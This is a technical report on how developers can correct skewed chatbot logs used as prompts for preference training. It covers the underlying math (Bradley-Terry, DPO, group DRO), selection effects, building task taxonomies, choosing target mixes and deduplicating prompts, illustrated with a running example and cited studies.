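# Correcting skewed chatbot logs for preference training: deduplication, stratified sampling, reweighting, synthetic prompts and exploration

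## Why prompts from chatbot users are a skewed sample

In preference training, someone picks the better of two responses to the same request, and the developer trains the language model to respond more like the chosen one. For a company with a deployed chatbot, the obvious source of requests is its log, which stores users' prompts, the chatbot's responses and any feedback. Logged prompts are real, plentiful and cost little to collect, but they come only from people who chose that chatbot, and cover only tasks those people thought it could handle. Developers can correct the mix in several ways, from deleting duplicates to having a model write extra prompts. Which of these helps depends on why some prompts are missing from the log.

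### From a logged prompt to a trained model

Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a judgement that one response ($y_w$) is better than the other ($y_l$). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, in which the model under training writes both responses and human labellers choose between them.

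To train on such choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden strength, and the chance that it wins is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is $e^r$, where the score $r$ can be any number, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

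A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs this score. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable, which means minimising the average over all $N$ pairs of the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the winner at 2 and the loser at 1. It then gives the actual judgement a probability of 0.73, and the pair adds 0.31 to the sum. If the scores were swapped, the pair would add 1.31.

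Only the difference between the two scores matters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the same holds for any amount that depends only on the prompt. Scores on different prompts therefore share no common scale, and a low average score is weak evidence that the chatbot does a task badly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. When engineers picked the lowest-scoring prompts to find hard ones, they over-represented role-play and romantic conversations fourfold, because longer conversations scored lower.

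Developers use the reward model to train the chatbot itself, or policy, a term that treats the chatbot as a probability distribution $\pi$ over responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts and the second term penalises drift away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A skewed log can do damage twice here, first in the pairs that teach the reward model and then in the prompts on which the policy practises. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe many later projects copied, used 33,000 prompts for the first step and 31,000 for the second, according to the textbook.

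Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. They start from the policy that would maximise the objective above and solve for the score that it implies, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, which leaves a loss in the policy alone:

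$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Recent training recipes combine both methods with other stages, and for mathematics and code they rely on rewards from programs that check the answers. Preference pairs matter most for tasks that cannot be checked this way, such as giving advice or explaining something.

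Whichever route a developer takes, the loss is an average over the prompts in the dataset. If the prompts are sorted into kinds, and kind $k$ has share $\alpha_k$ and average loss $\mathcal{L}_k$, the total loss is $\sum_k \alpha_k \mathcal{L}_k$. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of prompts are about coding and 1% are about employment law. Reducing the coding loss by 0.01 then lowers the total by 0.009, while reducing the employment-law loss by 0.5 lowers it by only 0.005. A large model can in principle learn both, because its response depends on the prompt. For such a model, the harm probably comes more from having too few employment-law judgements to learn what a good answer looks like than from their low weight in the loss.

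A log is skewed only relative to a target mix, which is the shares of tasks, topics, languages and users that the developer wants in the training prompts. A developer who wants to satisfy current users with their current requests can use the log's own shares as the target. Those shares become a problem when the target includes future users or requests that users have given up making.

### One prompt on its way into the data

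Suppose a night nurse in Lille wants to know whether her hospital can change her shifts at two days' notice. Her question must pass through a series of selections before it can be used to train a model. The French government's public chatbot arena, compar:IA, documents several of these selections unusually well. Visitors type a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one.

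A chatbot's logs contain prompts only from people who use it, and developers can influence who those people are through advertising but can't control it. The chatbot arena compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts by February 2026, about a third of them on science and education. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) suspect that this share reflects heavy use in schools and universities. A national platform for certifying digital skills has since built the arena into its AI course, and the team expects this to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026.

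Next, she has to think the question is worth typing. She may have asked a legal question last year and got a muddled answer, or she may assume that a chatbot knows nothing about French hospital rules, so she asks a colleague instead. This kind of selection is the hardest to deal with, because unasked questions leave no record and the developer has to guess what they were.

The user also has to accept the developer's terms for logging. On compar:IA, she must tick a box consenting to reuse of her data before she can write anything, so if she refuses, the dataset records nothing from her visit. The site doesn't require an account, which makes it easier to start using but also means that its operators know very little about who is missing from the data.

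The prompts that users do send then go through filters, which the developer controls completely. Before publication, compar:IA uses a language model to check each conversation for personal data and discards the entire conversation, along with its votes, if the model detects any. This removes about 5% of conversations, and the losses are unlikely to be even. A question that names an employer, a ward and a medical reason for refusing night shifts is much more likely to be deleted than a question about photosynthesis.

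Far more prompts usually pass the filters than a developer can pay to have judged, so the developer draws a subset for annotation. At Meta, Nie and colleagues remove prompts that closely resemble each other, then sample the rest to match either the original traffic or preset levels, and trained annotators compare responses. Outsiders seldom see this step. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose about their training data, found that crowdworkers wrote their own prompts on the spot for Anthropic's 2022 paper, and that the company's later publications gave no further information on how it selects prompts.

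Users' own ratings are a second source of judgements, but a selective one, because users choose when to give them. compar:IA has about 250,000 votes and 600,000 prompts, though one vote can cover a conversation of several prompts, so the ratio is not a response rate. Nie and colleagues found that users tended to skip the thumbs-up button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to press it after a concrete answer or when saying thanks at the end of a conversation. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed so much between tasks that a model could predict approval by recognising the task, without assessing the response. The team ended up using thumbs-up predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses, and not in reinforcement learning.

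The propensity of a given kind of prompt is its chance of getting into the data, which is the product of its chances of passing each stage. The invented figures below show how moderate differences multiply.

| Stage | Who decides | Debugging code | Employment law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses this chatbot | User | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Thinks the task worth asking | User | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Allows logging | User, on the developer's terms | 0.9 | 0.7 |
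| Passes the filters | Developer | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| Enters the annotation sample | Developer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All five together | | 0.026 | 0.0011 |

For every 10,000 times someone has a task of each kind, debugging yields about 265 training prompts and employment law about 11, a ratio of roughly 24 to 1. The developer's own two stages, which it can look up, account for a factor of only 1.2. The remaining factor of 19 comes from users' decisions, most of which the developer can't see. Correcting with recorded probabilities alone would leave nearly all of this skew in place.

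### Few prompts, no prompts, and responses that are too alike

Because the log contains some prompts of this kind, even if only eleven, a developer can sample them more heavily from a bigger log or give each example more weight. The drawback is that a few people's questions then represent everyone's.

Neither move has any effect where the propensity is zero, because those prompts are outside the log's support, the set of prompts that have some chance of appearing. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) describes the formal version of this requirement for inferring causes from observational data. It is called positivity, the assumption that for every kind of case the probability of each treatment lies strictly between 0 and 1. The survey notes that positivity can be tested from observed data, which is true for recommender systems because they have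 a record of the items they did not show. A chatbot's log has no entries for the questions nobody asked, so the developer needs a list of tasks from another source to discover an empty category.

Indirect evidence from Nie and colleagues suggests that a reward model may not generalise well to tasks missing from its training data. A reward model that they trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of the judgements in its newest batch of ready-made conversations, but with only 57.2% in October's batch, where random guessing would get 50%. Adding the October data to the training set raised agreement on that batch to 72.1%. This isn't a clean test of missing tasks, because the product and the annotators' questions also changed, so the batches may differ in more than the tasks they contain.

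The third gap is in the responses, and it could remain even in a log full of employment-law prompts. Suppose the chatbot answers the nurse's question twice and both answers rely on the same repealed rule. The annotator picks the more readable one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, this judgement trains the reward model on readability but not on the rule. Collecting more questions from more nurses would not help as long as the same model writes both answers in the same way. The pair of responses has to change, for instance by taking the second one from a different model.

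### How a skewed log can skew further

People stop bringing a chatbot the tasks it does badly. Those tasks then supply fewer prompts, so the next model trains on them less and does them worse relative to other tasks, and people bring it even fewer of them. A developer creates this feedback loop, even without intending to, by regularly retraining on fresh logs to minimise average loss.

The formal version comes from Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their users belong to groups $k$. In round $t$ the expected number of users in a group is $\lambda_k^{(t)}$, and the current model $\theta^{(t)}$ gives them an average loss, or risk, of $\mathcal{R}_k(\theta^{(t)})$. A retention function $\nu$, which falls as the loss rises, gives the fraction who stay, and $b_k$ new users arrive each round:

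$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(\mathcal{R}_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k, \qquad \alpha_k^{(t+1)}=\frac{\lambda_k^{(t+1)}}{\sum_{j}\lambda_j^{(t+1)}}.$$

The next model trains on data with the shares $\alpha_k^{(t+1)}$. For a chatbot, $k$ can stand for a kind of task. Suppose 1,000 new people arrive for each of two tasks every round, and the fraction of users who stay is one minus the loss. If the losses stay at 0.2 and 0.5, the numbers of users settle at 5,000 and 2,000, so the log is split 71 to 29 even though equal numbers of new people arrive for each task. Retraining on that log then tends to widen the difference in loss.

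A classifier can come to fail one group even if it starts out serving every group about equally well. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues gave two groups the same size and nearly the same accuracy. In most runs, random fluctuations still led the classifier to lose accuracy rapidly on one group after about 300 rounds. A training loss that gives extra weight to examples the classifier handles badly kept accuracy at about 0.8. However, they note that no algorithm can protect a group that has almost no chance of appearing in the sample.

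All of this is theory and simulation, and none of it measures a chatbot. The closest to real use is a text-autocomplete study with 1,000 survey responses from paid online workers, who typed out tweets in African-American or Standard American English and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers fitted retention curves to the answers and simulated the rounds, because a live experiment would have cost too much. Applying the results to kinds of task instead of groups of people is a further stretch, since a nurse can give up on legal questions and still use the chatbot for recipes. A developer also can't infer the loop from a task's falling share of prompts. If a million students join compar:IA, the share of legal prompts will drop even if the legal answers improve.

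### Which correction can close which gap

Finding the gaps in a log requires sorting its prompts by task and choosing a target mix, though these steps don't fill the gaps. A task with no prompts in the log will show up as a gap only if the task list comes partly from outside the log.

When a type of prompt is scarce in the log but not absent, a developer can correct for this in three ways. It can delete duplicates and cap repeated requests, so that popular prompts take up less of the data. It can divide the log into strata (groups such as topics or task types) and draw a set number of prompts from each, which works as long as the scarce strata still have unannotated prompts. Or it can use inverse propensity weighting, which divides each example's weight by its chance of being in the data. Weighting adds no information, and a few heavily weighted examples can make estimates as imprecise as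 those from a much smaller dataset.

A stratum with no prompts needs new ones, and a language model can write them. These synthetic prompts can also add to a stratum that has only a handful. They don't supply the judgement of the people missing from the logs, so the developer still has to find someone competent to compare the answers. The older alternative is to pay people to write the prompts, as in Anthropic's 2022 work.

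When responses are too alike, the remedy is to show users exploratory responses, which the system rates below another response, partly to learn how users judge them. This widens the comparisons only for prompts that somebody still sends. If exploration uncovers a better way to answer the nurse, the next model may keep more users like her. Exploration would then be the only correction here that also acts on the feedback loop, though nobody has shown this for a chatbot.

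## Sorting the log by task and choosing the mix to aim for

A log doesn't come with task labels. One person labeling a million prompts at ten seconds each, without breaks, would need almost four months, so developers use clustering software to group similar prompts and a language model to name the groups. This produces a taxonomy, a list of kinds of prompt with each one's share of the log. The same log can look evenly spread under one reasonable taxonomy and lopsided under another. Sorting the log doesn't determine the target mix, which developers have to choose separately.

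### How prompts become a taxonomy

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pipeline of this kind, used on prompts from a public arena like compar:IA. The team first used an embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar lists. Clustering works poorly on lists that long, so they compressed each one to five numbers with UMAP, which tries to keep similar prompts close together. Another algorithm, HDBSCAN, then picked out 600 dense regions, or clusters, of at least 32 prompts each. Finally, the team had GPT-4-Turbo write a topic label for each cluster from ten of its prompts.

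Clusters made by embedding raw prompts can follow wording instead of intent. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Who Defines "Best"?*, which sorted 135,634 judgements that the same site collected between April and July 2025. They had GPT-5 mini write a short English description of each prompt's topic, then embedded the descriptions. The Lille nurse's question in French should then land near an English question about changed rotas, not near a French poem about night shifts. The idea came partly from Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude.

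Jung and colleagues clustered the prompts with k-means. The researcher fixes the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm assigns every prompt to the nearest of $k$ centres, moving the centres until the assignments stop changing. They chose 400 clusters, and GPT-5.2 proposed broader groups for them. A fully automatic hierarchy like the one Clio builds had given them categories at inconsistent levels of generality, so they corrected the result by hand, adding 10% of the higher-level categories and moving 13% of the clusters. The final hierarchy has 8 categories at the top level, 53 in the middle and 400 at the bottom.

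The choice of algorithm matters most for rare tasks. HDBSCAN leaves a prompt unassigned if it lies in no dense region. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic* (Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) excluded about 24,000 such prompts from its analysis. If a cluster must contain at least 32 prompts, eleven employment-law prompts can't form one, so they would probably be left unassigned too. K-means would assign each of them to a cluster, perhaps with other legal questions or with questions about hospitals. A developer who wants to find rare tasks should therefore read a sample of the unassigned prompts and of the prompts furthest from their cluster's centre.

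To find tasks with no logged prompts, the developer can use an outside list such as O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and work activities, or the 24 categories OpenAI uses for ChatGPT conversations. A language model can assign each logged prompt to an entry on the list, and the entries left with no prompts may be tasks missing from the log. Some entries will be empty because people rarely need a chatbot for the task, as with operating a crane.

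### Why the number of clusters changes the skew

Chiang and colleagues reported that their largest cluster contained only about 1% of the prompts, and took this as a sign of diversity. Jung and colleagues, with newer data from the same site, reported a heavy skew, with about 30% of prompts concerning software development or AI. Usage may have changed in between, but the two findings are compatible. Thirty programming clusters of 1% each would look like many small topics in a chart of clusters, but would add up to one dominant use when grouped into top-level categories.

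Coarser sorting of Arena data also produces topics with large shares. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o name the topics of 18,319 conversations, which gave 3,012 different names. They merged these into 74 topics and kept the 21 that each covered at least 1% of the data. The largest, engineering and technology, covered 27.43%. Bhandarkar and colleagues settled on 29 topics, and the ten largest contained 78.3% of the classified prompts.

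This makes "equal shares" an ambiguous target. Three of the eight top-level categories that Jung and colleagues use are software development, infrastructure, and data and AI. Giving all eight categories the same share would raise the technical share from about 30% to 37.5%. Merging the three into one category first would cut it to about 17%, even though the users are the same.

Jung and colleagues tried six values of $k$ from 100 to 600. Larger values gave more specific clusters but left fewer judgements in each, which made it harder to tell two models apart within a cluster. Preference training involves a similar trade-off, since 10,000 pairs spread over 400 clusters average only 25 per cluster. It seems sensible to cluster finely to see what is in the log, then merge clusters whose responses the same people could judge by the same standards.

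Vodrahalli and colleagues offer some evidence on where those standards differ. They used GPT-4o to infer why each voter preferred the winning response. In computer science, the reasons were mostly accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness. Humour hardly appeared, whereas humour and originality were much more common in arts and humanities. These reasons are a model's guesses, although a panel of 50 human raters picked the same ones more than 70% of the time. A reward model trained mainly on coding judgements would have few training examples in which humour made people prefer a response.

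### Topic, task and difficulty

The nurse's question is about employment law, but she might want the chatbot to explain the rule, write a letter to her manager or calculate the notice period. Any of these tasks could be easy or hard. A log with enough legal prompts can still have almost no requests for legal letters.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, classifies each conversation by purpose (such as work or coursework), topic and manner of use. The labels differ in reliability. For purpose, the automatic classifier agreed well with 194 hand-labelled conversations, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For manner of use, kappa was 0.55, and only 35% of the conversations the classifier labelled as expressive were expressive. If a developer used that classifier to reserve a fifth of the training data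 for expressive conversations, about two-thirds of that fifth would not be expressive.

Categories can also overlap. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, started from 37,426 short English prompts in WildChat, a public log of conversations with free GPT-based chatbots. GPT-4o classified 26,070 queries as open-ended, meaning they have many good answers, and 8,817 as having a single right answer. It then tagged each open-ended query with one or more of 17 types. Creative content accounted for 58.0% of these queries, alternative writing genres for 38.5%, and several other types for more than 20% each, so the shares add up to far more than 100%. Overlapping categories are fine for describing a log, but a target mix needs either one category per prompt or a rule for counting prompts that belong to several.

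Difficulty varies widely within a topic. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had GPT-4-Turbo compare GPT-4's responses with those of a weaker model, Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on Python game programming but only 65.0% on Python basics. Thirty prompts give rough estimates, but this gap is too large to be due to chance. If all the coding pairs in a dataset came from Python basics, the dataset could match the target share for coding exactly and still teach the reward model little about hard programs.

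To measure difficulty without the model that will later do the judging, a developer can pay experts. The cheaper method uses the reward model's scores. Low average scores had given Meta's engineers far too much role-play, so Nie and colleagues switched to the variance: they generate several responses to each prompt, score them all and prefer prompts on which the scores vary widely. The Bradley-Terry model suggests one reason why this works better. Its scores are only defined up to an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt, and

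$$\mathrm{Var}_y\big[r(x,y)+c(x)\big]=\mathrm{Var}_y\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

so the arbitrary amount shifts a prompt's average score but leaves its variance alone. The method has a blind spot. If every response to the nurse relies on the same repealed rule, the scores may barely vary, and the prompt will look easy.

Even a careful taxonomy leaves out many differences between chat logs. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, labelled conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M (a million conversations from Chatbot Arena and an earlier demo site) and ShareGPT (conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share). The labels covered what the user was trying to do, the topic and how later messages followed up on earlier ones. For each pair of datasets, they selected equally large subsets with the same share of every category, and matched the number of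 turns and the length of the user's messages. A simple classifier given only the users' messages still identified the source dataset 74.9% to 83.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Matching the categories lowered its accuracy by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

Some of what remains may be harmless, such as habits of phrasing that don't affect which response is better. But the result is a reason not to assume that a log with the right mix of tasks also represents the right population. However much a developer raises the share of legal questions, they will still come from the kind of people who already ask this chatbot about the law.

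### What people ask chatbots, and what public logs contain

Usage studies suggest that a public log is a poor source for the target mix, even for developers without much traffic of their own. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted ChatGPT messages by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80%. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the breakdown as about 29% guidance, 24% information and 24% writing. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages.

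The 30% for software and AI on Arena is about seven times that figure, though the categories don't match exactly and the two measurements come from different periods. Much of the gap probably reflects who visits Arena, since Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models. The ChatGPT figures are biased in the other direction, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans and excludes the company's coding tool, Codex, and its products for businesses and schools. If someone programs with Codex all day and asks ChatGPT for a recipe in the evening, those data include only the recipe request.

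WildChat is skewed in yet another way. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares the log's Australian conversations with OpenAI's global shares. Self-expression accounts for 16.7% of the Australian conversations, compared with 7.5% globally. Writing accounts for 33.2%, and practical guidance, the most common use in the 2025 study, for only 14.7%. The comparison can't separate any difference between Australia and the world from the difference between WildChat users and ChatGPT users.

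The mix of topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M is harder to determine, because its best-known topic analysis may be about a different dataset. Bhandarkar and colleagues name LMSYS-Chat-1M as their source, but they report votes between models, and Chiang and colleagues state that the log contains no preference data. Several of the models in the analysis also came out after the log's collection period, April to August 2023. The analysis probably used another release from the same site. Suh and Chang's classifier correctly distinguished LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations from WildChat's 78.7% of the time before any matching, so those two logs aren't interchangeable either.

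Each task's share of traffic also changes over time. In the 2025 study, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages while information-seeking grew from 14% to 24%. The share of work-related messages also fell, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute mainly to existing users changing their habits and less to new kinds of user arriving. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar change among individual participants, who started with a narrow set of uses and gradually asked more questions about health and mental health. A target copied from last year's traffic may therefore give too little weight to the questions where a bad answer does the most harm.

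### A running example

The rest of the report uses one invented log of 1,000,000 prompts: 50% everyday questions, 30% writing, 15% coding, 4% document summaries and 1% tax and legal forms. The developer can afford 10,000 preference pairs and aims to split them equally among these five tasks, with 2,000 pairs for each. The developer also knows of a sixth task from an outside list, but the log has no prompts for it.

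Equal fifths keep the arithmetic simple, but they are only one of several defensible targets. The table shows how four of these targets would divide the budget.

| Task | Prompts in the log | Pairs: same shares as the log | Pairs: log shares, diminishing returns | Pairs: equal shares | Pairs: weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 500,000 | 5,000 | 4,134 | 2,000 | 3,623 |
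| Writing | 300,000 | 3,000 | 2,941 | 2,000 | 2,174 |
| Coding | 150,000 | 1,500 | 1,853 | 2,000 | 2,174 |
| Document summaries | 40,000 | 400 | 767 | 2,000 | 580 |
| Tax and legal forms | 10,000 | 100 | 305 | 2,000 | 1,449 |

### The case for current traffic

The simplest target is the log's own mix. It roughly matches the requests the chatbot will receive next week, and the developer doesn't have to decide whose needs count for more. An improvement in answers to everyday questions affects fifty times as many requests as the same improvement on forms.

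Caring only about current requests does not, however, mean copying their shares into the training data. The first hundred judgements on a task usually teach a reward model more than the ten-thousandth hundred. Suppose that the error on task $k$ falls with the square root of the number of pairs $n_k$, and that pairs for one task teach nothing about another. If $p_k$ is the task's share of the traffic, the average error is proportional to

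$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{\sqrt{n_k}}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_k n_k = 10{,}000.$$

The sum is smallest when moving one pair from any task to any other makes no difference, which happens when $n_k$ is proportional to $p_k^{2/3}$. The fourth column of the table shows the resulting counts, with 305 pairs for forms instead of 100. The exact exponent depends on the assumptions, and training on one task also helps a model somewhat with others, but even a developer who cares only about current users should still flatten the mix a little.

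The main experimental evidence for following traffic comes from Meta, where Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same model. They trained one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic, then gave the two models to randomly chosen groups of users. The copy trained on the latest traffic had 10.6% higher engagement depth (average activity among users who were active at all) and 1.6% higher engagement breadth (the average share of periods in which a user was active). The team gives no confidence interval for either figure. Depth alone could rise because light users leave, but breadth rose too, so that is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

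The experiment changed more than the mix of tasks. A prompt in Meta's system is a fixed piece of conversation that includes the chatbot's earlier replies. So the model trained on the latest traffic continued conversations in nearly its own style, while the other continued conversations that older models had begun. A separate experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests that these earlier replies matter. They removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the earlier replies in its prompts. The advantage of recent traffic could come largely from such effects, and little from the mix of tasks.

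The experiment also compared two kinds of traffic. Neither arm had equal shares or extra weight on neglected tasks, so a developer can't learn from it whether those targets would do better or worse. It does support refreshing the prompts regularly, whatever shares the developer chooses. Meta doesn't copy its traffic exactly, either. For example, its rules reserve at least 10% of the sample for the opening exchange of a conversation, because first impressions strongly affect whether users stay.

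Engagement is a poor guide to quality. People may talk longer to a character that amuses or flatters them, and a nurse who gets a correct answer in one message produces less engagement than one who has to ask four times. Fitting the traffic closely also has limits as a way to raise engagement. Meta's twelfth version had a win rate of 70.7% on user traffic, according to the reward model, but only 43.7% on conversations from staff and contractors. When it went live, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the user traffic they had used to train the reward model.

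### The case for equal shares, and for weighting by need

Equal shares are attractive when the developer distrusts the log. If forms make up 1% of prompts partly because the chatbot used to fill them in badly, that figure is a poor measure of how many people need help with forms. Giving all five tasks equal shares avoids carrying that bias into the next model. It also gives the developer enough judgements on each task to notice where the reward model fails, which would be hard with only 100 pairs on forms.

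Equal shares are arbitrary, though, because they depend on how the tasks are divided, as Arena's eight categories showed. Splitting "everyday questions" into cooking, travel and health would triple their combined weight relative to forms. Equal shares can also spend a fifth of the budget on a task that really is minor. In the example, the large tasks become moderately less accurate. Under the square-root assumption, cutting everyday questions from 5,000 pairs to 2,000 raises their error by 58%, while raising forms from 100 pairs to 2,000 cuts their error by 78%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an error on a form matters, which equal shares don't take into account.

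A target weighted by need or stakes gives each task a weight $s_k$ for how much harm a bad answer does, and the task's target share is proportional to $p_k s_k$. The last column of the table uses weights of 1 for everyday questions and writing, 2 for coding and summaries, and 20 for forms. Forms get the highest weight because a wrong figure on a tax return can lead to a fine, whereas a dull birthday message does little harm. With these weights, forms get 14.5% of the budget despite being 1% of the log.

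The weights are hard to set because somebody has to choose 20 over 5 or 50, and the log has no information about that. If the developer wants to count people who never ask, $p_k$ must also come from outside the log, for example from the number of people who file a tax return each year. These estimates will be crude, but I would still rather see them written down than have the developer use the log's shares without deciding whether they are right.

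More pairs on high-stakes tasks only help if the people judging them can recognise a correct answer. Jung and colleagues studied maths prompts on Arena that had a definite solution. When two language models judged exactly one of the two responses to be correct, voters chose that response only 74% of the time. Voters may well do worse on tax forms, since a user who knew the right figure wouldn't have needed to ask.

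### The case for the worst-served task

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, sets no fixed shares. It trains the model to do as well as possible on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_k \mathcal{L}_k(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_k q_k\,\mathcal{L}_k(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $q$ ranges over every possible mix. The two sides are equal because the worst possible mix puts all its weight on the worst group. Jumping from one group to the next would make training erratic, so in practice the algorithm shifts the weights gradually. After each step, it multiplies $q_k$ by $e^{\eta \mathcal{L}_k}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed, and rescales the weights to add up to one. With two tasks at equal weight, losses of 0.3 and 0.6, and $\eta=1$, the weights become 0.43 and 0.57. If the second task stays worse,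 its weight keeps growing.

Group DRO is ethically appealing because it does not sacrifice any task to improve the average. A robust loss also has a practical benefit, as it stopped accuracy from collapsing for one group in simulations by Hashimoto and colleagues. Their version needed no group labels, whereas group DRO needs a taxonomy, and any faults in that taxonomy affect the training.

For preference training, $\mathcal{L}_k$ can be the Bradley-Terry loss, which gives a reward model that is robust across groups, or the DPO loss, which gives a robust policy directly. Another version keeps an ordinary reward model and trains the policy to maximise the lowest average reward of any group. This suits groups of people who disagree about the same prompts, but it works badly for groups of tasks because reward scores on different prompts have no common scale.

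The loss-based versions have a different problem, because people disagree more about some tasks than others. Suppose annotators split 90 to 10 on coding pairs and 50 to 50 on poems. A reward model that predicts these proportions exactly has an average loss of 0.33 on coding and 0.69 on poems. Group DRO would keep moving weight to the poems, where no improvement is possible. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements on each pair of responses to open-ended queries and often found the annotators divided. A developer can reduce the problem by having several people judge a sample of pairs from each task, estimating the task's lowest achievable loss and subtracting it before comparing tasks.

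Group DRO can also give small groups too little weight. A large model can memorise 100 judgements on tax forms, and its training loss on forms then drops to almost nothing. The algorithm responds by removing the weight it had added, although the model would still do badly on new forms. Measuring each group's loss on pairs that the model hasn't trained on avoids this, but it leaves even fewer pairs for training in groups that are already small. The sixth task in the running example has no prompts and therefore no measured loss, so group DRO gives it no weight, however badly the chatbot would do it.

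## Removing duplicates and capping repeated requests

Suppose 60,000 of the 500,000 everyday questions in the running example are copies of one template, a meal-planning request that a popular video told viewers to paste into the chatbot. A random draw of 10,000 prompts would include about 600 copies, so the developer would pay for 600 judgements on nearly the same question. Removing copies is an obvious first correction because it needs no new data and no target mix. But it does need a rule for when two prompts count as the same, which is harder to get right than it looks.

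### What counts as the same prompt

The strictest rule removes only exact matches, usually after normalizing the text so that trivial differences don't hide a copy. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, converted every prompt to lower case, removed everything except letters and digits, and kept one copy of each result. Under this rule "Hello!" matches "hello", but "What is C?", "What is C++?" and "What is C#?" also match, even though they are about three different programming languages.

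A looser rule treats prompts as duplicates if they share a long opening. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this rule for InstructGPT. It works well when people paste the same page of instructions above a different email each time, but it misses copies in which the email comes first. It can also treat different requests as duplicates, such as when two people paste the same contract first, then one asks for a translation and the other asks whether a clause is legal.

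Repeated phrases can also appear in the middle of a prompt. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) searched English conversations for 7-grams (runs of seven words) and dropped any conversation whose first user message contained one that appeared more than 100 times in the whole log. Unlike the other rules, this one doesn't keep a representative copy. It can also remove requests that have little else in common, since "I want you to act as a" is seven words long.

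The loosest common rule compares the embeddings that developers also use for clustering. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The RMGAP researchers grouped prompts with a similarity of at least 0.70 and kept one from each group. They used a greedy algorithm, which in its usual form takes the prompts in turn and keeps one only if it falls below the threshold with everything kept so far. The result depends on the order. If A and B have a similarity of 0.75, B and C also 0.75, and A and C only 0.60, then starting with B leaves one prompt and starting with A leaves two.

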